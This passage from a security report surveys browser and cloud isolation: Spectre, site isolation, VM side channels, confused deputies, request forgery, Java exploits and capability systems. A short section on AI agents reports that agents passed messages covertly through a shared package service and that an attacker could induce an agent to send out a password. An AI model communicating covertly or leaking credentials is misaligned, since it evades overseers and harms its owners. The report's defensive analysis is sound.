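V8's developers concluded that the only effective defence was to move sensitive data out of the process. Chrome's engineers had started work on site isolation years earlier, to contain attackers who take over a renderer. Spectre added what Reis and colleagues call a memory disclosure attacker. This attacker can read everything in the renderer but can't control it or send false messages to the browser process. Reis and colleagues consider this a more persistent threat, because there may be no browser bug to fix.

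Giving each site its own process does not help if the browser delivers other sites' data to that process. A hostile page could request someone's private data file as if it were a picture. The picture would fail to appear, but the data would already be in the memory of the page's process, called the renderer. Chrome therefore uses Cross-Origin Read Blocking, which filters out web pages and JSON and XML data files from other sites before they reach the renderer.

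Many servers mislabel their files, so the filter also inspects the beginning of each file. Relying on labels alone would block 20 percent of replies, many of them scripts that pages need. With inspection, the filter blocks less than 1 percent, but it also lets some mislabelled private files through.

Embedded frames were the most disruptive part of the project. An advertisement or video inside a page often comes from a different site and now needs its own process, although the user still sees one page. Even searching a page for a word became complicated, because the browser process has to collect results from several renderers without revealing to one site whether the word appears in another site's frame. The project took five years, and around 350 contributors added or changed about 450,000 lines of code.

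In October 2018, Reis and colleagues compared two equal groups of Chrome users on Windows, one with site isolation and one without.

| Measure | Median without | Median with | 99th percentile without | 99th percentile with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes | 4.4 | 6.2 | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Memory per renderer (MB) | 87.2 | 42.3 | 714.2 | 509.7 |
| Total browser memory (MB) | 610 | 685 | 5,777 | 6,274 |

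Chrome needed up to 50 percent more renderers, but each was smaller, so total memory use rose by only 9 to 13 percent. The time before a page first showed any content rose by at most 2.25 percent. Chrome limited this delay by starting the new process while it waited for the network and by keeping a spare process ready. Going back to an earlier page slowed down more, from 177 to 227 milliseconds at the faster end of the range, because the browser often has that page stored and does not wait for the network.

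Where site isolation is on, Chrome restored SharedArrayBuffer and other precise timers and removed the compiler defences. Its developers now assume that a page can read the memory of its own process. They no longer try to prevent this, and instead try to keep sensitive data out of that process.

The new arrangement also has a timing leak. In *Timing-Based Browsing Privacy Vulnerabilities Via Site Isolation*, Jin, Kong and colleagues found that an attacker could use it to tell which sites from a chosen list a user had loaded. This exposes browsing habits, which is much less serious than exposing the contents of an email account.

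### Attacks on browsers since 2018

In 2021, Google's security engineers published a working Spectre attack on a public web page, leaky.page, to persuade web developers to take the threat seriously. Röttger and Janc (2021) report that it read memory at about 1,000 bytes a second in Chrome 88 on an Intel processor. It also worked on several other processors, including Apple's M1, without major changes. A slower version leaked 60 bytes a second using clocks with a resolution of one millisecond or worse, at least ten times coarser than Chrome's 2018 clock setting.

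The demonstration confirmed that three years of work had not stopped the reads within a process, though it did not break site isolation. The data that could leak therefore depended on what the process held. Röttger and Janc advised sites to send their files with instructions that forbid other sites from loading them, since a browser can't always identify which files are private.

Spook.js showed that data can leak between pages when the boundary is drawn around a whole site. Chrome may put pages from the same registered domain into one process, even when different people wrote them. Kaspersky's *Spook.js, a scary bedtime story* describes how researchers took a password from Tumblr, where strangers' blogs share a domain. They also took data from the password manager LastPass and a private image from a Google server. Reis and colleagues had listed attacks within a site as a known gap in 2019.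 They proposed letting web sites ask for a separate process for each origin, because imposing this on every site would have broken too many pages.

Safari was slower to separate sites into different processes. iLeakage, an attack published in 2023, exploited this by having a page open another site in a new window that shared its process. Apple fixed this by moving such windows into their own processes.

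SLAP and FLOP, published in 2025, exploited a different sort of prediction, in which some Apple processors guess which address a program will read from next or what value it will find there. Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* that researchers have used such predictions on M2 and M3 chips to read sensitive data from Safari and Chrome. Mcilroy and colleagues had warned in 2019 that processors speculate about more than the outcomes of checks. A compiler defence tied to those checks would not have been enough, but moving the data to another process is a defence that doesn't depend on which prediction goes wrong.

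### Leaks between virtual machines

Site isolation depends on the hardware and the operating system to keep one process's data from another. Reis and colleagues treated attacks across that boundary as a problem for the makers of processors and kernels, because an application cannot repair the boundary itself. The same is true of virtual machines. A virtual machine (VM) is an emulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host machine by a program called a hypervisor. Cloud companies use VMs to run different customers' software on one physical machine.

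*VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak across this stronger boundary, which the researchers disclosed in September 2025. A hostile VM could read memory from the hypervisor's process on the host. The two ran separately, but both influenced the predictions of the same part of the processor. According to the researchers' summary, quoted by Openwall (2025), this predictor did not distinguish between host and guest on any AMD Zen processor, including the newest. The leak also affects several generations of Intel processors.

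The leak ran at 32 bytes a second, and the researchers extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes, according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*. The Linux kernel documentation explains that Linux now clears the stored predictions after a potentially hostile VM has run and before the hypervisor's process continues. Existing defences against this family of attacks had not been applied to the hypervisor's process, though Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says they can deal with the problem.

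Kaspersky considers a real attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because some processors can encrypt a VM's memory. That seems fair for VMScape itself, but the flaw was still there after seven years of work on Spectre, in one of the boundaries that the browser makers' solution relies on.

### One process for thousands of customers

Cloudflare continued to separate strangers inside a single process after browsers had stopped. Its Workers service, which runs customers' programs on servers around the world, puts tens of thousands of customers into one process so that their programs start quickly. It relies on V8's isolates, which Cloudflare says keep each program's code away from memory outside its own isolate. Spectre threatens this arrangement, so Cloudflare stopped the clock a program could read while it was computing, allowed no shared memory, and built a detector that moved suspicious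 programs into a separate process.

In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen describe how Cloudflare tested these defences on its live service, using only programs the researchers controlled. They read a login token from another customer's position in the same process at up to 12 bits a second, with more than 99 percent accuracy. At that speed, a 256-bit key would leak in about 21 seconds, compared with over two hours for an earlier attack that read 120 bits an hour.

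The stopped clock failed because a program that can contact an outside server can use that server to tell the time, as Lipner had explained in 1975. Schwarzl and colleagues see no way to prevent this while the program may connect to remote machines. The detector failed because it separated a suspicious program only after the program had finished, and some programs could stay active for hours.

Cloudflare has since improved its detector to handle long-running programs. It also adopted the V8 sandbox, which removes many of the raw memory addresses that the attack exploited. In September 2025 it added a hardware barrier called memory protection keys. Each customer's memory has a key, and the processor blocks access by any program without the matching key.

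All those customers share only about 12 keys. If Cloudflare assigned them at random, the hardware would block about 92 percent of reads between customers. Cloudflare therefore arranges the keys so that neighbouring regions of memory never have the same one. Schwarzl and colleagues consider hardware protection the most effective defence for a shared process, though Schwarzl and Pedersen say it does not fully protect against Spectre.

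Schwarzl and colleagues also discuss LeakLess, a research design that applies the browser makers' lesson here. It stores secrets outside the shared process, in a separate component that adds them to outgoing requests when needed. Developers have to mark which data is secret, and a program that computes with confidential data still needs it in memory. The design suits passwords and access tokens, which a program usually only has to pass on.

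### Agents on shared hardware

An AI agent's code may run on the same physical machine as other people's programs, and the risk of a leak depends on what separates them. If the barrier is the programming language's own rules, as it was on Cloudflare Workers, Spectre applies directly. Separate VMs leave fewer openings, but VMScape shows that the processor can still leak data between them.

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has stolen another customer's data through a hardware side channel, and little evidence that human attackers have. A year after Spectre's disclosure, V8's developers knew of no attacks outside research and experiments. Schwarzl and Pedersen found no sign that anyone had exploited the Cloudflare weakness over three years. This is less reassuring than it would be for sandbox escapes, because a side-channel attack may leave no file or broken rule for investigators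 to find.

The most likely explanation is that attackers have easier methods. If an agent has a password in its files and a network connection, an attacker who can influence the agent may simply get it to send the password. Keeping credentials out of the agent's sandbox would prevent both this kind of theft and theft through the cache.

Covert channels can also let two agents communicate when they are supposed to work independently. In 2026, agents passed messages through a package service they shared, without exploiting the processor. Lampson would have called this a storage channel, where one program writes something that another can read. He also required a confined program to keep no information between calls. An agent whose files survive between tasks fails this requirement, even if it has no network access while it works.

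Lampson's less demanding option, limiting the leak rate, would help protect some data. At 12 bits a second, a megabyte would take more than a week to leak, so a large collection of files would be fairly safe during a short task. However, an access key is small enough to leak in seconds.

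## How are trusted components tricked into acting for an attacker?

Programs outside the sandbox accept requests from inside it, and an attacker can sometimes get one of them to do something the attacker isn't allowed to do. An attacker who can do this does not always have to break out of the sandbox or read secrets through the processor's cache.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translated users' code for the machine, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX, and it stored the statistics there.

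The billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could find no good place in the compiler to fix the problem. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some users might be entitled to send output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared in the directory. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody added the licence. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

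Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can induce to act for them. The compiler needed the authority of the user who ran it for debugging output and the authority of its licence for statistics, but it could not tell the operating system which one it meant to use. The licence was a form of ambient authority, which is permission that applies to everything a program does, regardless of who requested the action.

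Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. A request to open the billing file on the user's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of permission besides file access. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each clause that allowed more access created security holes in programs that had been safe, and each restriction broke programs that people legitimately used.

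Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. He worked for the maker of a capability-based system and admitted changing "inessential details" of the story, but the same problem later appeared in browsers.

### Requests that carry the user's cookies

After a user logged in to a bank's website, the browser traditionally attached the bank's cookie to every request it sent there, even if a page from another site had caused the request.

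The standard example is cross-site request forgery, which Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues describe in *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection* (2013). A hostile page includes an image whose address is the bank's page for transferring money. The browser requests the image and attaches the bank's cookie. If the bank checks only the cookie, it may carry out the transfer. The attacker doesn't take over any process, and the same-origin policy doesn't prevent the attack because the hostile page never sees the cookie and doesn't need to read the bank's reply.

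West and Goodwin (2016), in *draft-west-first-party-cookies*, call cookies a form of ambient authority. Network location can be another. Some companies' internal sites accept any request from an address on the company network, and an outside page can make an employee's browser send one. Attackers have used people's browsers in a similar way to change the settings of their home routers.

The usual defence is a secret token, a random string that the bank puts in its own page and requires in every request that changes something. Another site cannot read the page, so it cannot supply the token. Unlike the cookie alone, the token is evidence that the request came from the bank's own page.

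Tokens fully protect a site only if developers use them everywhere. In late 2012, Czeskis and colleagues found that Google, Amazon and PayPal logged users out through ordinary links without a token, so any other site could log its visitors out of them. Flickr used a token but kept it the same across sessions and put it in some web addresses, which browsers save in their histories and servers save in their logs.

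A browser can also send the server a header identifying the origin that caused a request, as Stanford Web Security Research proposed in 2008. The header identifies the site but not the page. A bank that trusts a broker's account pages therefore can't distinguish their requests from those caused by a malicious post on the same broker's forum.

Later repairs changed the cookie itself. W3C's *Standardizing Security Semantics of Cross-Site Cookies*, a working draft, compares the settings of an attribute called SameSite:

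| Setting | When the browser attaches the cookie | Security, in W3C's rating | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Only when the request comes from the cookie's own site | High | Low |
| Lax | Also when the user follows an ordinary link from another site | High | Medium |
| Lax with Chrome's two exceptions | As for Lax, with some allowances for older sites | Medium | High |
| None | On requests from any site | None | High |

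Few sites adopted the Strict setting for SameSite cookies, because a logged-in user who follows a link from another site appears to be logged out. Chrome made Lax, which allows some exceptions, its default, and developers can still choose None. W3C would like browsers to stop attaching cookies when one site submits a form to another, but recommends that they keep attaching them for now where developers have chosen None, because online card payments depend on it.

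Blocking third-party cookies for privacy has limited security value. The blocking is commonly based on the site in the address bar, so an advertisement embedded in a page can still send requests to that page's site with the user's cookies attached.

Request forgery remains common despite these defences. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it third, up from fourth a year earlier, and links it to 1,750 recorded flaws, up from 1,301. None of those flaws was in the catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Developers evidently keep making the mistake, though the newer cookie rules may have made it less useful to attackers.

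### Renderers that name someone else's site

In Chrome's early multi-process design, the browser process was a confused deputy because it gave a renderer the cookies of any origin the renderer requested. Barth and colleagues noted that an attacker who controlled a renderer could also read pages from servers behind a company's firewall. The attacker could not reach those servers, but the browser process could, and it fetched web addresses for any renderer that requested them.

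Site isolation fixed this by locking each renderer to one site, so the browser process can check requests against its own record of the lock instead of the origin the renderer supplies. An uncompromised renderer checks its own requests before sending them, so Reis and colleagues treat a forbidden request as reason enough to shut the renderer down.

Chromium's document on compromised renderers describes several kinds of protection:

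| Protection | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the named origin | The browser process compares the origin in a message with the renderer's lock | Saved passwords, stored data, messages between sites |
| Limiting the channel | The browser process gives the renderer a connection that works only for its own site or origin | Cookies, databases |
| Using the browser's own record | The browser process looks up which page the renderer holds | Permission to use the user's location, choice of password |
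| Keeping data and decisions outside | More privileged processes filter replies, assemble the visible page and write sensitive request headers | Private files, the contents of embedded frames |

Two flaws that Reis and colleagues presented in 2019 show the difference between adding a check and limiting what a renderer can send. One was in IndexedDB, a database that web pages can use to store data in the browser. The browser process accepted whatever origin the renderer included in a request, so a hijacked renderer could list, read and delete other sites' databases. Chrome's engineers removed the origin from the request. The browser process now assigns an origin to each connection when it creates it, so the renderer can't supply a false one.

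The other flaw involved blob addresses, which are temporary addresses a page can create for its own data. A hijacked renderer could register one under another site's origin, and the browser process would load the attacker's content into that site's process. Google paid the finder $8,000. To fix this flaw, the engineers kept the origin in the request and added the missing check against the lock.

Adding a check fixes only the feature it is added to. In PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code*, Chrome engineer Nasko Oskov lists recent bypasses in payment handlers, offline storage, network connections and blob addresses. A check can also fail because the browser's record of a process's privileges is wrong, as when Glazunov got the browser process to mark his process as privileged.

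A browser extension could run scripts inside a web page and use them to fetch data from every site the user had allowed the extension to access. Those requests came from the page's renderer, so the browser process could not distinguish them from requests by an attacker who had taken over the page. No check on the request could solve this, so Chrome's engineers began moving the requests into the extension's own process.

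The repairs seem to have worked well against the attacks they were meant to stop. Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let a page bypass the same-origin policy and read other sites' documents. Chrome received nine such reports in the six months before site isolation reached users and two in the six months after, and site isolation limited the harm from both. The numbers are small, and researchers may have started looking elsewhere, but site isolation's protection does not depend on finding each bug.

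Some gaps remain in Chromium's list besides the images and faked clicks mentioned earlier:

- A hijacked renderer can still send another site a request that carries SameSite cookies. The cookie defence against request forgery therefore assumes that the attacker has not taken over the renderer.
- On Android, sites without their own process share renderers that have no lock. Some checks on stored data cannot stop a hijacked shared renderer from reaching a site that does have its own process.
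- Chrome's developer tools can read and change everything on the page a developer is inspecting. Chrome runs them in a separate process and assumes that no attacker ever controls it.

### Java applets and the chain of callers

Java's designers tried to prevent confused deputies years before Chrome existed. An applet was a small Java program that a web page could include and a browser plug-in would run. Its sandbox let it do little more than display pages and connect to the server it came from. But applets relied on Java's standard library, which had full permissions, including permission to open files. Without a further rule, an applet could have used the library as a deputy to open files for it.

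Java used a rule called stack inspection. A running program's call stack lists the functions that are waiting for other functions to finish. Before the library opened a file, Java's security manager checked the call stack. If an applet was anywhere on it, the security manager normally refused the request, however many trusted library functions stood between the applet and the file. A request therefore had only the permissions shared by every function on the stack.

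In Hardy's case, this rule would have protected the billing file, because the user who requested the write had no permission to make it. But it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics. Java addressed this problem by letting a library function explicitly mark an operation as privileged, so that the inspection stopped at that function and ignored its callers.

This design was attractive because most library programmers could write ordinary code without thinking about who might call it, and reviewers could focus on the few places where the library authorized an operation. It also controlled individual operations without putting each applet in a separate process.

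Some Java library functions checked only their immediate caller instead of the whole call chain, and attackers exploited this. If an applet could get a trusted part of the library to call such a function, the applet received something meant only for trusted code. *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, 2016) collected 87 public exploits, reduced them to 61 distinct ones that worked, and found that 22 of those used a confused deputy of this kind.

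Attackers mostly used these deputies to reach internal parts of the library that could turn off the security manager. One security manager served the whole Java virtual machine, so once it was off, nothing checked the applet's requests. In all, 56 of the 61 exploits bypassed the sandbox completely.

In August 2012, the CERT Coordination Center warned that a Java applet could give itself any permission. Oracle, which maintained Java, issued a fix on 30 August, but Security Explorations, a Polish research company, found another flaw soon after. The US government's computer emergency team published another Java alert on 10 January 2013, which GCVE reproduces.

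According to Holzinger and colleagues, patches often closed the reported hole but left its cause in place, so attackers could substitute a similar flaw and reuse the rest of the exploit. One exploit for a 2013 flaw in Java 7 still worked on a 2016 version of Java 8 with minor changes. Oracle also kept adding to the list of library packages that applets could not use. It grew from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a later version of Java 8, much as Tymshare's rule for opening files had grown.

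Chrome ran Java and other plug-ins outside its sandbox, so an applet that defeated Java's security manager met no second barrier. According to Barth and colleagues, Chrome could not simply move plug-ins into its sandboxed renderers because plug-in makers expected one copy to serve the entire browser, and Flash needed access to the camera, the microphone and the disk, partly to update itself. Chrome had an experimental option for sandboxing plug-ins, but it could make them unstable or stop them from updating.

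A single copy of a plug-in that serves every site does not fit a design that locks each process to one site. Browser makers could not impose their own checks without breaking plug-ins, and they could not fix the plug-ins' code themselves, so removing support was the more reliable remedy. By 2019, Reis and colleagues were describing Java applets, Flash and the old plug-in interface as disappearing from the web, and noted that attackers were increasingly targeting the renderer instead.

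### Ordinary bugs or a faulty design?

One could read these cases as ordinary bugs, with Chrome's engineers forgetting a check and Java's programmers exposing functions they should have hidden. The Java study partly supports this view. Twenty-eight of the 61 exploits, or 46 percent, needed only one step, and Holzinger and colleagues considered these hard to prevent systematically because the flaws were so varied.

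Java also failed in places where it did not rely on ambient authority. It protected some internal classes in a way that resembled capabilities, since any code that obtained a reference to one could use it without another check. Those references leaked, and 32 of the exploits used such classes. Holzinger and colleagues recommended replacing this design with permission checks, which is the opposite of Hardy's advice.

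But similar failures keep appearing where a program's authority comes from its position rather than from the request. The compiler could write to the billing file because of the directory it was in. Java's shortcuts granted access based on the immediate caller, and a bank accepts a forged request because it comes from the customer's logged-in browser. ForumTroll's escape worked because Windows treated a special number as a reference to whichever process was using it. An AI agent has a similar weakness when it reads a stranger's message while holding its owner's permissions.

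Only four of the Java exploits abused permissions that the library granted explicitly, while more than 20 abused permissions it granted implicitly. Holzinger and colleagues take this to suggest that explicit grants are easier to control, though they call for more research. Their sample is also biased, because 52 of the original 87 exploits came from Security Explorations, whose researchers may have favoured certain kinds of flaw. Still, Holzinger and colleagues estimate that changing or replacing the functions that checked only their immediate caller would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits, which no patch for a single flaw could do.

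Request forgery is the attack least well explained by a bug. The browser followed the rules for attaching cookies, and the bank received a valid one. Web developers could add tokens to each form, but browser makers had to change those rules to protect sites whose developers had forgotten to.

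## What did capability-based designs achieve?

Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that carries the right to use what it names. (This meaning is unrelated to an AI model's capabilities.) A program can get a capability by creating the resource or by receiving the capability from another program that holds it, but knowing a file's name does not give a program the right to use the file.

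Researchers have built capability systems since the 1960s, but few people have used one on a desktop computer. Most of the evidence about them therefore comes from prototypes, partial versions and proofs.

### Hardy's compiler with capabilities

If Tymshare's compiler had run on a capability system, the staff would have given it a capability to the statistics file when they installed it. A user who wanted debugging output would have chosen a file, and the command program acting for that user would have given the compiler a capability to it. The compiler would have used the first capability to write its statistics and the second to write the debugging output.

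A user's request for the billing file would fail at the command program, because the user has no capability to that file and so cannot pass one on. The compiler does not have to check for the billing file or determine who may write to which files, and nobody has to update a rule when a new sensitive file appears in the directory.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, trace this result to two properties. The first is the absence of ambient authority, which means a program has to choose which of its permissions to use. A careless program could still try every permission it holds until one gave it access to the billing file. The second property prevents this: a program cannot refer to a resource without also having the authority to use it. The compiler therefore cannot receive just the name of a file that the user may not access.

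Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and FreeBSD, already has something close to a capability. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. The command `cat` can copy a file using descriptors that the user's shell has opened for it, so it needs no rights of its own to any file. The command `cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it has to run with all the user's rights. *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms*, a set of MIT lecture notes, recommends passing a descriptor for another reason. If a privileged program checks a file name and then opens the file, an attacker can swap the file in between.

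### Revocation and confinement

Windows and Unix mostly use access control lists, which are stored with each file and record who may use it. Textbooks often draw access control lists and capabilities as one grid, with users as the rows and files as the columns. Each column is a file's access control list and each row is a user's set of capabilities, which suggests that the two are equivalent.

Miller and colleagues object that the grid shows rights at a single moment and leaves out how they change and how a program refers to a file. The grid also obscures a practical difference between access lists and capabilities. Lists need stable names for the people or programs on them, so in practice they name user accounts, and every program a user starts has the same rights. A capability system can give each running program its own set of rights.

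Critics also said that nobody could take a capability back. Once Bob holds a reference to a file, even the file's creator cannot take that reference away. Miller and colleagues accept this but describe a way around it, which David Redell published in 1974. Alice creates a small forwarding program and gives Bob a reference to that instead of to the file. The program passes Bob's requests on to the file until Alice turns it off. Bob still has his reference afterwards, but neither it nor any copy he has given away gives access to the file.

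The objection about confinement was more serious. In 1984, Earl Boebert argued that capability systems could not enforce the standard military rule that a program cleared for secrets may not write to less secret files. In his example, a low-level program has a capability to write to a low-level file, and it stores that capability where a high-level program can read it. The high-level program then uses the capability to write secrets into the file.

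Boebert's attack works if a capability is only a string of bits that programs can copy like any other data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a program that may read data from a file cannot necessarily read capabilities from it. If no channel between the levels carries capabilities, the high-level program never gets the capability it needs. More generally, a program can pass something to another program only if it already has a capability to that program. A group of programs with no chain of capabilities leading outside the group cannot acquire one. Jonathan Shapiro and Sam Weber proved in 2000 that this kind of confinement works in the design of EROS, a capability operating system.

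Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* claims less than Lampson asked for in 1973. It claims confinement only for overt channels and excludes covert and side channels.

The debate continued in 2015 on a cryptography mailing list, in messages titled *Capability Myths Demolished* after the paper. Gutmann (2015) complained that anyone can demolish "myths" by choosing examples carefully and proposing theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. Frantz (2015) quotes a milder criticism from Jerry Leichter, who liked the paper but thought it cheated a little by answering each complaint with an extension to the capability model.

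Leichter's criticism of the forwarder is somewhat unfair, because a forwarder is an ordinary program and needs no change to the system. But Miller and colleagues do compare access control lists as people use them with capabilities at their best. In a working system, somebody has to write the forwarders, remember to use them, and notice every stray reference that links a confined program to the outside. Experiments are needed to show how well people do this.

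### The DarpaBrowser

One of the first tests was the DarpaBrowser, a web browser that the company Combex built in 2002. Combex wrote it in E, a programming language in which every reference to an object is a capability. The browser was meant to accept a rendering engine that might be malicious. The engine would receive a page to display and an area of the window to draw in, but no access to the user's files and no network connection of its own.

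The browser ran under CapDesk, a desktop whose programs start with almost no authority. Miller (2006) explains in *Robust Composition* that when a user double-clicks a file or drags it onto a program, CapDesk gives the program a capability to that file. The user grants permission by doing what they would have done anyway. Chromium's file upload dialog later used the same principle.

Miller offers a way to picture the benefit. Let pᵢ be the chance that an attacker corrupts or confuses program i, and let dⱼ be the damage that someone could do by abusing asset j. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the program has authority over the asset and 0 if it does not. The exposure is then roughly

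Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ dⱼ aᵢⱼ

On an ordinary desktop, nearly every aᵢⱼ is 1 because each program can use everything its user owns. CapDesk sets most of them to 0. Repeating this step inside a program can keep a mathematics library from reaching the address book, and the reductions multiply. Miller adds that nobody has the numbers needed to fill in the formula.

David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Dean Tribble reviewed the DarpaBrowser in early 2002 and concluded that its architecture could confine a hostile rendering engine. The implementation had flaws that would have let such an engine exceed its authority, but the developers could fix them without abandoning the design.

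E ran on top of Java and used Java's standard library, which was not designed for capabilities. Much of the risk was in taming, the task of deciding which library functions were safe to expose. For example, Joe-E, a later capability version of Java, blocks the function that turns any file name into a file, because a program with that function could reach files without being given a capability for them. One wrong decision among thousands can undo the confinement. Java's own designers had similar trouble hiding the library's internal classes from applets.

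The review is useful but limited evidence. Two people did it in a short time, and one of them, Tribble, was a contributor to E. Criminals had no reason to attack the browser, which Miller describes as a proof of concept, not yet a practical product. CapDesk also had to run with all of its user's authority to hand out parts of it, so a flaw in CapDesk would have exposed all of that authority.

### Capsicum

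Researchers at Cambridge and Google designed Capsicum to give existing programs some of these benefits without a new language or operating system. They presented it in 2010, and FreeBSD has included it since version 9.0.

Capsicum builds on file descriptors. A program starts normally, opens what it needs and then enters "capability mode", which it cannot leave. From then on, the kernel refuses any request that depends on a name shared across the whole system, such as a file path or a network address. The program can still use the descriptors it has, plus any that another program sends it. Each descriptor can also carry limits, so one program may only read a file while another may write to it. In Chromium, the browser process keeps its normal rights and the renderers run in capability mode.

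Capsicum's developers counted how much code or policy Chromium needed for each way of sandboxing its renderers.

| Operating system | Mechanism | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Access control lists and restricted tokens | 22,350 |
| Linux | seccomp, a filter on system calls | 11,301 |
| Linux | chroot, a restricted view of the file system | 605 |
| Mac OS X | Seatbelt, a policy on file paths and services | 560 |
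| Linux | SELinux, a system-wide security policy | 200 |
| FreeBSD | Capsicum | 100 |

The alternatives that needed the least code were not equally strict. For example, the chroot sandbox hid files but left the network open. The seccomp filter of the time allowed a process only a handful of system calls, so Chromium needed thousands of lines of extra code to vet and carry out the others. Chromium's renderers suited Capsicum because they already requested almost everything from the browser process.

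The table measures the effort for an application's developers. It doesn't include the work of adding Capsicum to the kernel or compare how often attackers escaped. It also predates Linux's programmable system-call filters, which were added in 2012 and which Chromium adopted.

Older programs caused more trouble than Chromium did. Two added lines put tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic, into capability mode, but it could then no longer look up the names of the machines it listed, because the system library that handled lookups opened a configuration file by name. The compression tool gzip took a fixed 2.4 milliseconds longer to run in a sandbox, which matters little for one large file but adds up over thousands of small ones.

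Capsicum still leaves the kernel as a target. Capability systems like Capsicum rely on the kernel to enforce their restrictions, so an attacker who corrupts the kernel can bypass them. In September 2024, FreeBSD's maintainers fixed a kernel memory error that they warned might allow an escape from Capsicum.

### Caja and the trouble with JavaScript

Google tried to turn JavaScript into a capability language. Its Caja project, which became public in 2008, let a web page include a third-party program without giving it control of the page. Caja translated the program into a restricted form of JavaScript with extra checks. The host page then passed the program references to the objects it was allowed to use, such as one panel of the screen. Google used Caja in Google Sites and Apps Script, which lets people write small programs for Google's office software.

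JavaScript made this hard because any script on a page can normally reach shared objects and change them. ADsafe, a similar system for advertisements, checked code without rewriting it and blocked a list of properties known to be dangerous. But web developers often add their own functions to JavaScript's shared prototypes, and those functions were not on the list. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2010 that an advertisement that had passed ADsafe's checks could have taken control of a third of the 100 most popular American web sites.

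That same year, Sergio Maffeis, John Mitchell and Ankur Taly studied what could be proved about such systems, using a mathematical description of JavaScript. They defined a component's authority as the set of things it could do to objects in memory. They called a language "authority safe" if a component can gain authority only by interacting with another component that has it, and never ends up with more than the two previously had combined. They proved that capability safety implies authority safety, which in turn means that components with suitably separate authority cannot interfere with each other. They then showed that a subset of JavaScript based on Caja was capability safe.

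The proof covers an idealised language, not the translator that Google shipped or the hundreds of browser functions through which a script changes the visible page. Maffeis and colleagues also proved authority safety for a larger subset of JavaScript that did not follow the capability model, so capabilities are not the only way to get this kind of isolation.

Caja's main weakness was that JavaScript and browsers kept changing. A translator like Caja has to handle everything a browser will accept, and each new feature can open a hole. Outside researchers and Google's engineers repeatedly reported ways to bypass it. Google stopped keeping Caja up to date with new research and retired it in January 2021. Apps Script had moved years earlier to ordinary embedded frames, where the browser isolates the code.

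The design company Figma had a similar experience in 2019. It ran third-party plug-ins inside its own page, using a library that separated JavaScript programs by controlling which objects they could reach. After researchers reported flaws in the library, Figma switched to a complete JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly, so plug-ins no longer shared objects with the page. Spectre had already weakened the case for language-level separation.

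One idea from this work that lasted was freezing JavaScript's shared objects before any untrusted code ran, so that no program could alter what the others depended on. Caja's developers came to rely on this measure, and Mozilla also uses it in the privileged part of Firefox, where it freezes prototypes.

### Walls inside a process

Software fault isolation confines compiled code to one region of a process's memory. The code has almost no ambient authority, and the surrounding program can then give it access to chosen functions one by one, though the technique is not itself a capability system.

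Google's Native Client, which Chrome included by default from version 14 in 2011, checked a program's machine code before running it. The checker rejected any program that might jump into the middle of an instruction, reach outside its memory or call the kernel directly. Developers used a special compiler to produce code that followed strict patterns, but Chrome did not have to trust that compiler because it checked the finished code. In Google's tests, the average slowdown was about 5 percent on 32-bit Intel processors and 7 percent on 64-bit ones.

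Pinkie Pie's 2012 attack started in Native Client but escaped through the graphics process, without breaking these memory rules. Google researchers did break them in 2015 using Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which rapidly accessing one part of a memory chip flips bits in a neighbouring part. The flipped bits changed instructions that the checker had already approved. Google responded by forbidding an instruction that the attack needed.

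Other browser makers never adopted Native Client, and in 2017 Google announced that WebAssembly would replace it on the web. All the major browsers support WebAssembly, which Rutgers' *Web security* describes as a portable binary format for code written in languages such as C, C++ and Rust. A WebAssembly program, called a module, uses memory arranged as one long array with addresses starting at zero. It cannot address anything outside the array, and it has no built-in way to open a file or contact a server.

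Everything else comes through imports. A module lists the functions it needs, and the program that loads it, called the host, decides what to supply for each. A module with no imports can only compute and return a result. This is close to Hardy's idea because each import gives the module both a permission and the means to use it. The protection depends on what the host supplies, and a host that provides a function for opening any file by name recreates the problem with `cp`. WASI, a standard set of imports for use outside browsers, took its design partly from Capsicum and gives a module access only to directories that the host has opened for it.

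WebAssembly was slower than Native Client in early measurements. In a 2019 comparison on a standard set of large programs, WebAssembly ran 45 percent slower than ordinary compiled code in Firefox and 55 percent slower in Chrome.

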